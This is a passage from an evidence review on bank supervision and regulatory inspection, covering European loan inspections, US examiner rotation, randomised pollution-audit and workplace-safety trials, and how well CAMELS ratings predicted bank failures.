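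In Portugal, supervisors chose which banks to inspect by size. In May 2011, the government had accepted rescue loans from the International Monetary Fund and European institutions, and the central bank, Banco de Portugal, had to find out whether banks were valuing their loans honestly. It sent teams into the eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. After a first round on household loans, the teams examined lending to construction and property firms in the second half of 2012 and other business lending in mid-2013. They reviewed loans one at a time and could question the borrowers.

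Large banks differ from small ones in many ways, so Bonfim and colleagues used a stricter version of the difference-in-differences comparison. For each firm that borrowed from an inspected bank and an uninspected one at the same time, they measured how its chance of getting new credit changed at the inspected bank relative to the other. They then compared that change between zombie firms and healthy firms. Comparing two lenders to the same firm removes the effect of anything that happened to the firm, such as a fall in its need for credit. The effect of anything that happened to the bank, such as a shortage of funds, is removed by comparing zombie and healthy firms at the same bank.

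### Recorded losses and new loans

Inspected Italian banks reported about 3.6% more bad loans than banks not chosen for inspection. The increase came in the first quarter after the inspection, which is hard to explain by anything except the inspectors' work. The inspected banks also set aside about 3.8% more money against these losses. Passalacqua and colleagues also give a larger figure, 12% of the stock of bad loans, but they got it by adding the gaps in four successive quarters, which counts the same loans four times.

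The Portuguese inspectors required the eight groups to recognise a further €861 million of losses in 2012 and €1.1 billion in 2013, each a little over 2% of the loans they had checked. The two rounds took 58 central bank staff and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours, which Bonfim and colleagues estimate cost around €10 million. That is about €200 of newly recognised losses for each euro spent on inspectors' time, excluding what the banks spent hosting them.

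After inspections, Portuguese banks became less likely to increase lending to zombie firms, although the inspectors had not told them to stop lending to anyone. Bonfim and colleagues defined zombie firms as those with debts larger than their assets. In an ordinary quarter, a bank had about an 18% chance of giving more credit to an existing borrower. The 2013 inspection lowered that chance by 3.7 percentage points, or about a fifth, for zombie firms. The 2012 inspection lowered it by 4.4 points among construction and property firms. When the researchers kept only the four smallest inspected banks and the four largest uninspected ones, which are closer in size, the 2013 effect was slightly larger. Zombie firms also became one to two percentage points more likely to default on an inspected bank within a year.

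The inspected Italian banks cut total lending by about 2.5%, and the cut fell on the weakest borrowers. Passalacqua and colleagues also followed firms with more than one lender and found that inspected banks reduced credit to firms with newly reclassified loans by about 66%, while credit to other firms grew by about 3.4% relative to uninspected banks. This comparison is partly circular, because a bank that has just declared a loan bad will naturally stop adding to it. But the pattern was similar when the researchers identified weak firms by their accounts or productivity instead. The inspected banks also took on more new customers than before, and these had better credit scores.

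### Whether the banks already knew

An inspector may tell a bank about a problem it had not noticed, or may force it to admit one it already knew about. The staffing studies cannot separate these two effects, and the inspection studies separate them only partly.

During the 2012 inspection, Portuguese banks kept refinancing zombie firms as before and cut back only after the final report. In the 2013 inspection, having been through one already, they began cutting back as soon as the inspectors arrived, before anyone had told them what the losses were. Bonfim and colleagues read this early response as a sign that the banks knew their loans were overvalued and wanted to spread out the cost of admitting it.

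In Italy, when an inspected bank reclassified a firm's loan as bad, banks that were eligible for inspection but not inspected still classified their own loans to the same firm as good a year later in 98% of cases. Those banks may have been hiding the problem, or they may have missed it. The inspected bank may also have been too harsh, although firms whose loans were reclassified had more debt and weaker cash flow than others.

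Inspections could also work by deterrence. Bonfim and colleagues tested this with the 2012 inspection, which covered only construction and property. If banks had become more cautious overall, they should also have cut off zombie firms in other industries. The researchers found no significant change among hotels and restaurants, and concluded that banks respond to the losses they have to record, not to the threat of further visits.

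This test is weaker than it looks because it uses fewer loans than the main comparison and its margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, nearly as large as the effects the inspections had elsewhere. The follow-up year also ran to the end of 2013, by which time the second inspection had covered hotels and restaurants too. If the main result holds for these industries, their refinancing should have fallen in the last months of that year. It did not visibly fall, which suggests the comparison may be too imprecise to detect any moderate change.

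The changes at the Italian banks went beyond single loans. A year after an inspection, the banks had fewer elected board members than before and more staff in their internal control units. Their equity rose by about 1.3% relative to uninspected banks. Passalacqua and colleagues think these changes explain the better lending, though the evidence is only that they happened together.

Differences between the two inspections may explain this. The Portuguese teams checked the value of loans. The Italian teams reviewed the whole bank, including its organisation, and the central bank could fine the bank's managers or have them declared unfit for their posts. Those penalties give managers a reason to change how they run the whole business, while having to correct some loan values mainly gives a bank a reason to treat those loans differently.

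### How long an inspection's effect lasted

Some effects lasted longer than others. In Italy, banks finished reclassifying loans within a quarter, but the stock of bad loans stayed higher because a bank normally can't reverse a loss it has admitted. The fall in total lending disappeared after about seven quarters. In Portugal, Bonfim and colleagues followed banks for only four quarters after each inspection, and they note that exercises of this size are too expensive to repeat all the time.

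Neither study shows whether a bank goes back to evergreening before the inspectors return. Passalacqua and colleagues followed each bank for two years, but Italian banks inspected more than once went an average of 1,360 days, or almost four years, between inspections. More than half of the inspected banks were inspected only once in the study's eight years.

There is some evidence that banks take more risk again once they know a review is over. Before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in 2014, it announced that it would review the quality of their assets. *Stressed Banks?*, a study of that review, documents that banks sold riskier securities and cut riskier lending after the announcement. Once the review had finished, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending. Banks can buy back securities within minutes,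 so they can easily look safe during an announced review, which is a good reason for the Bank of Italy to arrive unannounced.

The longest follow-up is in a later ECB study of commercial property loans, *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compared 22 large banks that received on-site inspections in 2021 and 2022 with 44 that received no special attention. They did the same for 15 banks that went through a "targeted review", in which supervisors assessed a bank's practices from their own offices. They measured the coverage ratio, the money a bank has set aside for losses as a share of its troubled property loans. The median across all the banks was 62%.

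| | On-site inspection | Desk-based review |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for correction per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Share of demands rated high or very high in severity | 60% | 28% |
| Average change in coverage ratio | Up 12 points | None that is statistically significant |
| Largest change in a single quarter | Up about 20 points, after six quarters | Up about 12 points, after two quarters |
| How long the increase lasted | About nine quarters | About two quarters |

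The supervisors who went on site also made more and harsher demands and followed them up, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their presence. The effects of a desk review might have lasted longer if it had made as many binding demands. Supervisors also chose the banks because of their risks, so Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations. Higher coverage means that a bank is better prepared for losses, but it doesn't show that the bank made safer loans.

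### The same bank under two examiners

Inspectors with the same access can still reach different verdicts. State-chartered banks in the US provide a good test of this, because a state agency alternates with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve in examining them, with 12 or 18 months between exams. The alternation follows a fixed schedule, so a worsening in the bank's condition is not what prompts the federal exam.

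*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare each bank with itself. Apart from ordinary changes over time, the bank, its managers and the rules stay the same from one examination to the next, while the examiner alternates. If both agencies applied the rules in the same way, neither should be systematically harsher. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a CAMELS rating of 3 or better. Seru, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that adding banks rated 4 and 5 did not change the results.

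Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, the same banks declared more delinquent and non-performing loans, held higher capital ratios and earned less on their assets. A change of examiner does not make borrowers stop paying, so most of the rise in bad loans probably came from banks admitting to problems they already had. Changes in reporting are less likely to explain the higher capital ratios, because admitting losses would by itself lower them.

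The rotation isolates the examiner's effect, which staffing changes cannot do. In terms of the inequality, state and federal examiners could differ in *p*, how much they find, or in *q*, how often they act on it. The evidence points to both. In the 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in staff and money, which affect *p*, and in how much each agency cares about the local economy, which affects *q*. They found no evidence that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Their 2012 version had attributed some of the gap to industry capture, so the finding that examiners differ is better supported than any one explanation for it.

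It is less certain that stricter examiners prevent failures. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures and more problem banks in states with more lenient supervisors, and the later version of the paper adds that leniency towards a particular bank predicts severe trouble there. But the rotation does not help show that leniency caused these outcomes, because a supervisor who cares about the local economy will be most lenient where it is weak, and banks there would fail more often under any supervisor.

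The banks also know the schedule, so one that tightens its practices for the federal examiners can expect a more lenient examination next time. Their responses to strict examinations in this mixed system therefore can't show how they would behave if every examination were strict.

### Whether strictness reduces lending

A state agency that is lenient with banks to protect local borrowers assumes that stricter supervision would reduce lending to them. Lending fell briefly after Italian inspections, which gives that assumption some support. Granja and Leuz (2022) tested it on a larger scale in *The Death of a Regulator*.

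Granja and Leuz study the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that oversaw thrifts after the savings and loan crisis. Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, and other federal agencies took over its institutions. The change affected about a tenth of all US deposit-taking institutions, according to an earlier version of the paper. All of them got new supervisors because the agency closed, regardless of each thrift's condition.

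Small-business lending by the former OTS institutions rose by roughly 10% on average, even though the new supervisors were stricter. Granja and Leuz found the increase mainly at well-capitalised institutions and especially at those that changed their management practices after the handover. They conclude that strict supervisors can push a bank to fix how it assesses and manages its loans, as well as make it recognise losses. This resembles the Italian finding on boards and control staff, and fits the suggestion from the US frequency studies that examiners find problems managers had missed.

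This result is an average, however, and an institution with little capital may well have had to lend less. Loan volume is also an awkward measure of risk, because it does not show how carefully lenders made the loans. Kandrac and Schlusche counted more commercial property lending by thrifts as risk-taking, whereas Granja and Leuz count more business lending as a benefit. Both readings can be right, since a loan officer who checks borrowers properly can safely lend more.

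### What supervisors can do from their desks

Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that banks' reports to regulators are valuable even if inspectors see things the reports leave out. He studied an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance, caused by a size threshold that determines how much a bank has to report.

At banks that the Fed watched less closely, Tobin's q, the market value of a firm relative to the book value of its assets, fell by about 1%. The market value of their shares fell by about 7% relative to book equity. This fall was larger because shareholders fund only a small part of a bank's assets but bear the whole loss in value. These banks also did more earnings management, using the freedom in accounting rules to make their profits look better or smoother.

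Less supervision did not raise the share price, whereas it should have done so if supervision were simply a burden on shareholders. Bisetti argues that supervisors who check a bank's figures save its shareholders some of the cost of watching the managers. His results show that reporting affects behaviour even when no examiner visits, but not that the banks took more risk or failed more often. Every bank in the inspection studies was already sending in regular reports, so the effects of an inspection come on top of whatever those reports achieve.

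Supervisors may also be able to learn more from reports than they used to. Brazil's central bank uses software to look for problems in the data that banks submit, and its staff then raise them with the bank. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and by tightening credit to less creditworthy firms. The Italian and Portuguese inspectors got much the same responses by going in person, so at least some of the effect of an inspection seems to come from confronting the bank with a specific discrepancy.

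This method works only when lenders report the same borrower differently. If every lender to a failing builder reports its loan as good, the reports agree but are wrong. In Italy, after inspectors reviewed one bank's loan files, that bank and other lenders classified loans to the same firm differently. A supervisor could have used that mismatch to question the other lenders without visiting them, but only after the first bank had been inspected.

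## Randomised trials of inspections and auditors outside banking

Natural experiments on banks always leave some doubt about whether the affected banks also differed in another way. Randomly choosing which banks to supervise more closely would remove most of that doubt, because two large groups formed by chance should otherwise be alike. Bank supervisors have hardly ever done this, but regulators of pollution and workplace safety have. Their trials test factors that also matter in banking, such as how often inspectors visit and who pays them.

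### Doubling inspections of factories in Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, regulates about 20,000 plants. It can order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and does so fairly often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test whether more inspections would make plants pollute less.

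J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes the design in a summary of the same title. The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts, of which 481 were randomly assigned to the treatment group. Treatment plants were due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The added visits were also assigned at random, so the board could not send them where it expected trouble.

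The treatment plants had more than twice as many inspections as the other 479 but complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues attribute the small effect to poor targeting of the random inspections. They estimate that when the board chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. The board was already visiting the worst polluters, so most of the random inspections went to plants that polluted less.

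Penalties at those plants were also likely to be lighter, because the board seldom punished moderate violations severely. In its records for 2008 to 2011, plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. In terms of the inequality from the first section, the random visits raised *p*, the chance of detection, mostly at plants where *q* × *c*, the expected penalty after detection, was small.

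The trial measured the value of random visits, which is probably well below the value of inspections in general. Duflo and colleagues also modelled the board's behaviour, and in their simulations the visits the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. The model also implies that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

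Studies tend to find larger effects when regulators choose whom to inspect. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants in the United States cut air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. But an agency may well inspect a plant because its emissions have just jumped, and some of that jump would have gone away without an inspection.

The Gujarat result is a reason to doubt that raising the minimum number of examinations for every bank would achieve much. It fits the estimate by Eisenbach and colleagues that extra supervisory hours have almost no effect at the best-rated banks and a considerable effect at the worst-rated.

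### Auditors whom the factory chooses and pays

The board also gets information from private auditors. Since 1996, many high-polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the board a report. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

This gives the auditor a reason to lie. An auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency attracts more clients. If both sides already know the report's conclusion, taking the measurements wastes money. Before the trial, plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800.

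As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 plants, and allowed the board to withdraw the licence of anyone who filed a false report. The board still thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely read them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

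Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to have such an audit, and chance put about half of them in the treatment group. For those plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice;
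- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the fee ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of the comparison plants without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

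Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant) lower than at comparison plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, as one would expect if only they faced severe penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

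The emissions result is less solid than the result on false reports because it depends heavily on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the arrangement mattered

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't separate their effects. But some audit firms worked for both treatment and comparison plants, and they reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although its timing was not random.

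Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, re-checks and higher fees each depend on the others to work. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. If nobody re-checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements if the fee does not cover their cost.

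Governments have adopted some parts of the reform tested in the trial. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat began to require random assignment of auditors in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that assign auditors to projects at random. Those rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they also mention audits assigned by a project's own developer, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for a central or pooled fund so that the audited company does not pay its auditor directly. We can't tell from the trial how well random assignment works without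 such a fund.

The audit system in the Gujarat comparison group was also very bad. Fees were too low to pay for honest work, and the regulator had stopped reading the reports. Where auditors have more to lose, changing who pays them may achieve less. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a few large audit firms with reputations to protect may behave better, though they think recent American experience shows that reputation alone is not enough. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. That applies to auditors of large banks, and probably to outside evaluators at AI developers.

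### Continuous measurement without penalties

A later trial in Surat, Gujarat, improved the measurement of pollution but left the penalties almost unchanged. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, studied meters that continuously measure the particles in factory chimneys. Treatment plants sent their readings to the pollution board, while comparison plants installed meters but did not report their readings.

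The board could not punish a plant based on a meter reading. Each week it sent a text message and an email to the five plants with the worst readings above the limit. A plant that stayed among the worst five got a letter in the second week, a meeting in the third and an inspection in the fourth. The board could start proceedings that might end in closure only if the inspectors' own sample exceeded the limit.

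Greenstone and colleagues found no difference in pollution between the two groups. One explanation they give is the lack of penalties. Another is that the comparison plants also had meters and may have cut pollution because they expected to have to report it, which would hide a real effect. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether measurement alone reduces pollution. Still, the result fits the inequality for the case where *p* is high and *q* × *c* is low.

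### Workplace inspections in California

Random inspections reduced worker injuries in California, where safety officials randomly choose some of the workplaces they visit. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected.

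In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A study of about 800 workplaces could easily miss a small effect on jobs, so the result is better evidence against large job losses than against small ones.

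Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found a similar effect in a second programme, federal inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had allocated partly at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, also a 9% fall. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

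The wider literature mostly reports similar results but is less rigorous. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range from 3% to 43%. Few of those studies assigned inspections at random, so the 9% estimate from the American programmes is a better guide. The only randomised controlled trial in the review found no significant effect on sick leave. The review also cites earlier reviews which found that the first inspection improved compliance most.

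Random visits achieved more in California than in Gujarat, probably in large part because of differences in who gains from hiding the harm, though the trials were not designed to explain the gap. An injured worker has a good reason to report the injury, because compensation depends on it. The employer bears some of the cost too, and Levine told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, so an inspector who points out an unguarded machine may be helping the owner. A factory in Gujarat saves money by polluting, the harm falls on its neighbours, and the auditor it pays also gains by keeping quiet.

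At a bank, careless lending that the managers had missed is like the unguarded machine. Evergreening is more like the Gujarat factory's pollution, because the bank and the borrower both benefit from hiding the bad loan, and insured depositors have little reason to look.

### Frequent harms and rare disasters

The harms in these trials are common and easy to measure. The federal figures imply that a typical inspected workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection, and a factory's waste water can be tested on any working day. Bank failures are much rarer, so a trial would have to be huge to measure an effect on them. Suppose that 1% of firms have a disaster each year and that closer inspection cuts this to 0.75%, a much larger proportional effect than the one in California. A one-year trial would need about 22,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance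 of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Measures that reduce frequent harms may not reduce rare ones. None of the studies in Schubert and colleagues' review examined occupational diseases, which can take years to appear. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that an agency that targets workplaces by injury rate alone will miss those that under-report injuries and those with dangers that have not yet caused serious harm. A statistical model trained on past injuries could miss the same workplaces.

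The re-checks in Gujarat also worked because a second person could repeat the measurement with the same equipment a few days later. Much of what bank examiners assess is a matter of judgement, such as whether a board understands the risks its bank is taking. When state and federal examiners disagree about a bank, a third opinion does not settle who was right the way a new water sample would settle a disagreement about pollution.

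## How well CAMELS ratings predicted bank failure

One way to check examiners' judgements is to see which banks later fail. If examiners learn something useful on site, the banks they rate badly should fail more often than other banks. A poor rating should also be a better guide to a bank's prospects than any forecast based on its published accounts.

### Scoring a rating as a forecast

US supervisors call a bank with a composite rating of 4 or 5 a problem bank. Using this label to predict failure can produce missed failures, where a bank without the label fails, and false alarms, where a bank with the label survives.

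Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25 of 5,000 banks fail in a year. Examiners had given a poor rating to 20 of those 25, and also to 5% of the 4,975 survivors, or about 249 banks. The examiners rated 80% of the failures and 95% of the survivors correctly, but only about 7% of the 269 poorly rated banks failed.

This happens because failures are rare, so even a small error rate among the survivors produces many more false alarms than correct warnings. The rating is still very informative. Only five of the 4,731 well-rated banks fail, about 0.1%, so a poorly rated bank is roughly 70 times as likely to fail. A 7% chance of failure easily justifies an extra examination, but it would be a poor reason to close a bank.

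The same examiners would appear much more accurate in a crisis. If 100 of the 5,000 banks failed and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the poorly rated banks would fail. The share of poorly rated banks that fail is therefore a bad way to compare the accuracy of ratings from calm and troubled years.

Examiners can miss fewer failures by giving more banks poor ratings, but they will also raise more false alarms. A fair comparison of two forecasts therefore either gives both the same number of warnings or uses a measure that covers every possible cutoff. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bank that fails had a worse score than a randomly chosen bank that survives. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect forecast would have an AUC of 1.

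How far ahead a rating predicts failure also matters, since a rating that turns bad a week before the bank closes is accurate but nearly useless. The ratings need a benchmark, and most studies use a statistical model based on banks' published quarterly accounts, which a supervisor could run without sending anyone to the bank.

A CAMELS rating summarises a bank's condition in only five grades, and a bad grade is meant partly to get the bank's problems fixed before it fails. Supervisors did not design the rating to predict failure, but the official description of a 5 refers to an extremely high probability of failure in the near term, so it is reasonable to ask whether banks with that grade fail.

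### How soon a rating goes stale

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, studied how long a rating stays useful after the examiners leave. The late 1980s were a good period to study because many banks failed and many had gone years without an examination. The rating was called CAMEL, without the S, because it had only five components then.

Cole and Gunther's benchmark was a probit model, a standard way to turn a weighted sum of numbers into a probability. It used seven items from a bank's accounts, each as a share of assets: equity, loans at least 90 days overdue, loans on which the bank had stopped counting interest, foreclosed property, net income, securities, and large certificates of deposit, which savers can withdraw quickly. They estimated the weights from accounts at the end of 1985 and failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They then applied those weights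 to accounts from the end of 1987 to predict failures between April 1988 and March 1990, so the forecasts used no data from the period they covered.

The study used ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in that period. It ranked the banks from worst to best, once by rating and once by the model, and counted how many failures fell in the worst tenth of each list.

| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by model |
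|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The worst tenth of the full sample is 988 banks. Flagging that many banks by their ratings would have missed about 63 of the 244 failures and raised about 807 false alarms. Using the model instead would have missed about 29 failures and raised about 773 false alarms.

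Ratings predicted failure as well as the model only when they were no more than two quarters old. The journal version of the study, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), reports that their accuracy began to decline in the second or third quarter after the rating.

The model placed 95% of the failures among banks with old ratings in its worst tenth, so these banks' accounts did contain warning signs. Their failures might have been harder to foresee, because the banks were not a random selection and examiners had probably put off visiting those that looked sound. A more technical weakness is that five grades are too few to pick out exactly a tenth of the banks, so Cole and Gunther had to rank banks within each grade by averaging the component ratings, which examiners do not intend anyone to do.

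Fresh ratings barely beat the model, by 89% to 87%, which is more surprising because a team that has read the loan files should know much more than could be learned from seven ratios. Cole and Gunther explain that examinations also help the model, because examiners make banks admit losses, which then appear in the accounts the model uses. A model using accounts that no examiner had checked would probably do worse.

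Most examinations are 12 or 18 months apart, so many ratings are still more than two quarters old. Their age seems to matter less than it did in the 1980s. Correia and colleagues examined ratings from 2000 to 2023 and got similar results when they kept only observations from just after an examination. One likely reason is that supervisors now return to troubled banks often. In the last year before a failure, the average gap between examinations was 177 days, compared with 415 days for all banks.

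### Supervisors and investors

For the largest banks, share and bond prices are another benchmark for supervisors' ratings. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, compared supervisors' assessments of large US bank holding companies with those of investors and bond-rating agencies. Their data cover 1989 to 1992, a difficult period for American banks.

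Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other forecast changes in a bank's condition. Supervisors' views were not strongly related to share prices. Berger and colleagues think different incentives may partly explain this weak relationship. Bondholders and deposit insurers lose money if a bank fails but gain little if it does very well, so they look mainly for signs of trouble. Shareholders also care about how large the profits could become.

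Supervisory assessments generally predicted later performance less accurately than either the stock or the bond market, except when they came from a recent inspection. The 1998 working paper stated the overall gap more strongly, calling supervisors "much less accurate", and the exception more tentatively. These results fit Cole and Gunther's finding, although they concern changes in performance, which are much more common than failures. Investors also can't replace examiners at most small banks, because those banks' shares and bonds are not publicly traded.

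*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measures how predictable ratings were, using about 25,000 examinations of 2,593 holding companies between 2005 and 2023. A model built from each company's accounts, market data and earlier ratings explained 70% to 80% of the variation in new ratings. The earlier ratings were confidential and already contained things that examiners had learned, so this result does not show that an outsider could have predicted most of what the examiners wrote.

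Ratings departed further from the model's prediction when examiners had better access. The average gap was 0.027 of a grade (about 12%) larger after on-site examinations than after off-site ones, and nearly all of the difference came from companies without publicly traded shares. Examiners based at least 50 miles away gave ratings 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction. These differences are small, and on their own they don't show that on-site examiners were right more often, since careless judgement would also move ratings away from the prediction. Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that the gaps are informative because they predict what the banks did later.

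### One year before failure and earlier

The banks that failed after the financial crisis had very poor ratings by the time they failed. Correia and colleagues had confidential ratings for around 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of these banks failed, more than four fifths of them between 2008 and 2012.

| | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 89% | 7% | 3% |
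| Failing banks, last five years | 52% | 12% | 37% |
| Failing banks, last year | 7% | 6% | 87% |

Few banks therefore failed with a good rating in their final year. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception, with a composite rating of 2 when it collapsed in 2023.

Ratings from earlier years predicted failure much less well. Failing banks had a 1 or a 2 about half of the time over their last five years, even counting the final year, when ratings were bad. For the first four of those years, the share was probably above 60%. At failed banks whose directors and officers the FDIC later sued, the composite and management ratings did not appear to worsen until one to two years before failure, according to Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of FDIC Lawsuits* (2012).

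According to the FDIC's history of the period, *Crisis and Response* (2017), there were 50 banks on the problem-bank list nationwide at the end of 2006. Over the next five years 417 banks failed, so at least 367 of them, or 88%, were not on the list then.

Correia and colleagues also compared ratings at each horizon with a simple model based on banks' financial accounts. The model used a bank's income, its reliance on expensive time deposits and its loan growth over three years. The figures below are AUCs for predictions that used only data available at the time, and all allow for the bank's age.

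| Failure occurs | Ratings | Public accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Over one year, a cutoff that marked fewer than 1% of surviving banks caught about 75% of failures. A looser cutoff that marked 5% of survivors caught nearly 90%. Only about 0.3% of banks failed in an average year, which implies that about one in five banks marked at the stricter cutoff would fail within a year, and about one in twenty at the looser cutoff. The 7% in the invented example lies between these rates. At either cutoff, the large majority of marked banks would be false alarms.

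Examiners' ratings and banks' accounts each contained information about failure that the other lacked. The accounts look nearly redundant in the first row of the table because, when failures are this rare, adding or removing a few hundred false alarms hardly changes the AUC. Correia and colleagues therefore also set the cutoff so strictly that it caught only the worst-looking tenth of the failures. Of the banks flagged at that cutoff, 28% failed within a year when the forecast used ratings alone, 29% when it used accounts alone, and 50% when it used both.

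Beyond a year, ratings fell behind mainly because they barely reflected rapid loan growth. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the following five, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than those of slow-growing banks. The FDIC's history sorts banks rated 1 or 2 at the end of 2006 by their lending for land development and construction, relative to their capital. In the top tenth, 22% failed within five years. Three quarters of that tenth either failed or fell to a rating of 3 or worse, compared with about 18% of the bottom tenth.

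This measure looks better in hindsight than it should, because the end of 2006 was just after the peak of a housing boom. The same ratio would have raised many false alarms a few years earlier. Some banks with heavy construction lending also came through the crisis in good condition, which the FDIC attributes largely to good governance. But the figures were in the public accounts, and examiners had rated all of these banks at least satisfactory.

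Correia and colleagues suggest two reasons. Supervisors may overlook risks in good times, as investors do. They may also be reluctant to restrain a growing, profitable bank because of the economic and political consequences. The FDIC's account offers some support for both. In 2003 its staff reviewed construction lending around Atlanta and found weak risk management, but concluded that population growth would sustain demand for houses. In March 2005 other staff warned the agency's risk committee that housing was starting to look like a credit-fuelled boom. The recommended response was more research, guidance and public communication. The agencies published final guidance on property lending in December 2006, after house prices had peaked.

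The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar view in 2015 after reviewing its work on several banking crises. Regulators had often identified weak management practices before capital began to fall, but examiners did not always press banks to fix them promptly or take future risks into account when setting ratings. In the inequality from the first section, *p* was higher than *q*, because examiners had detected the problem but were slow to act on it. Ratings can therefore predict failure poorly even when examiners have good information about a bank's problems.

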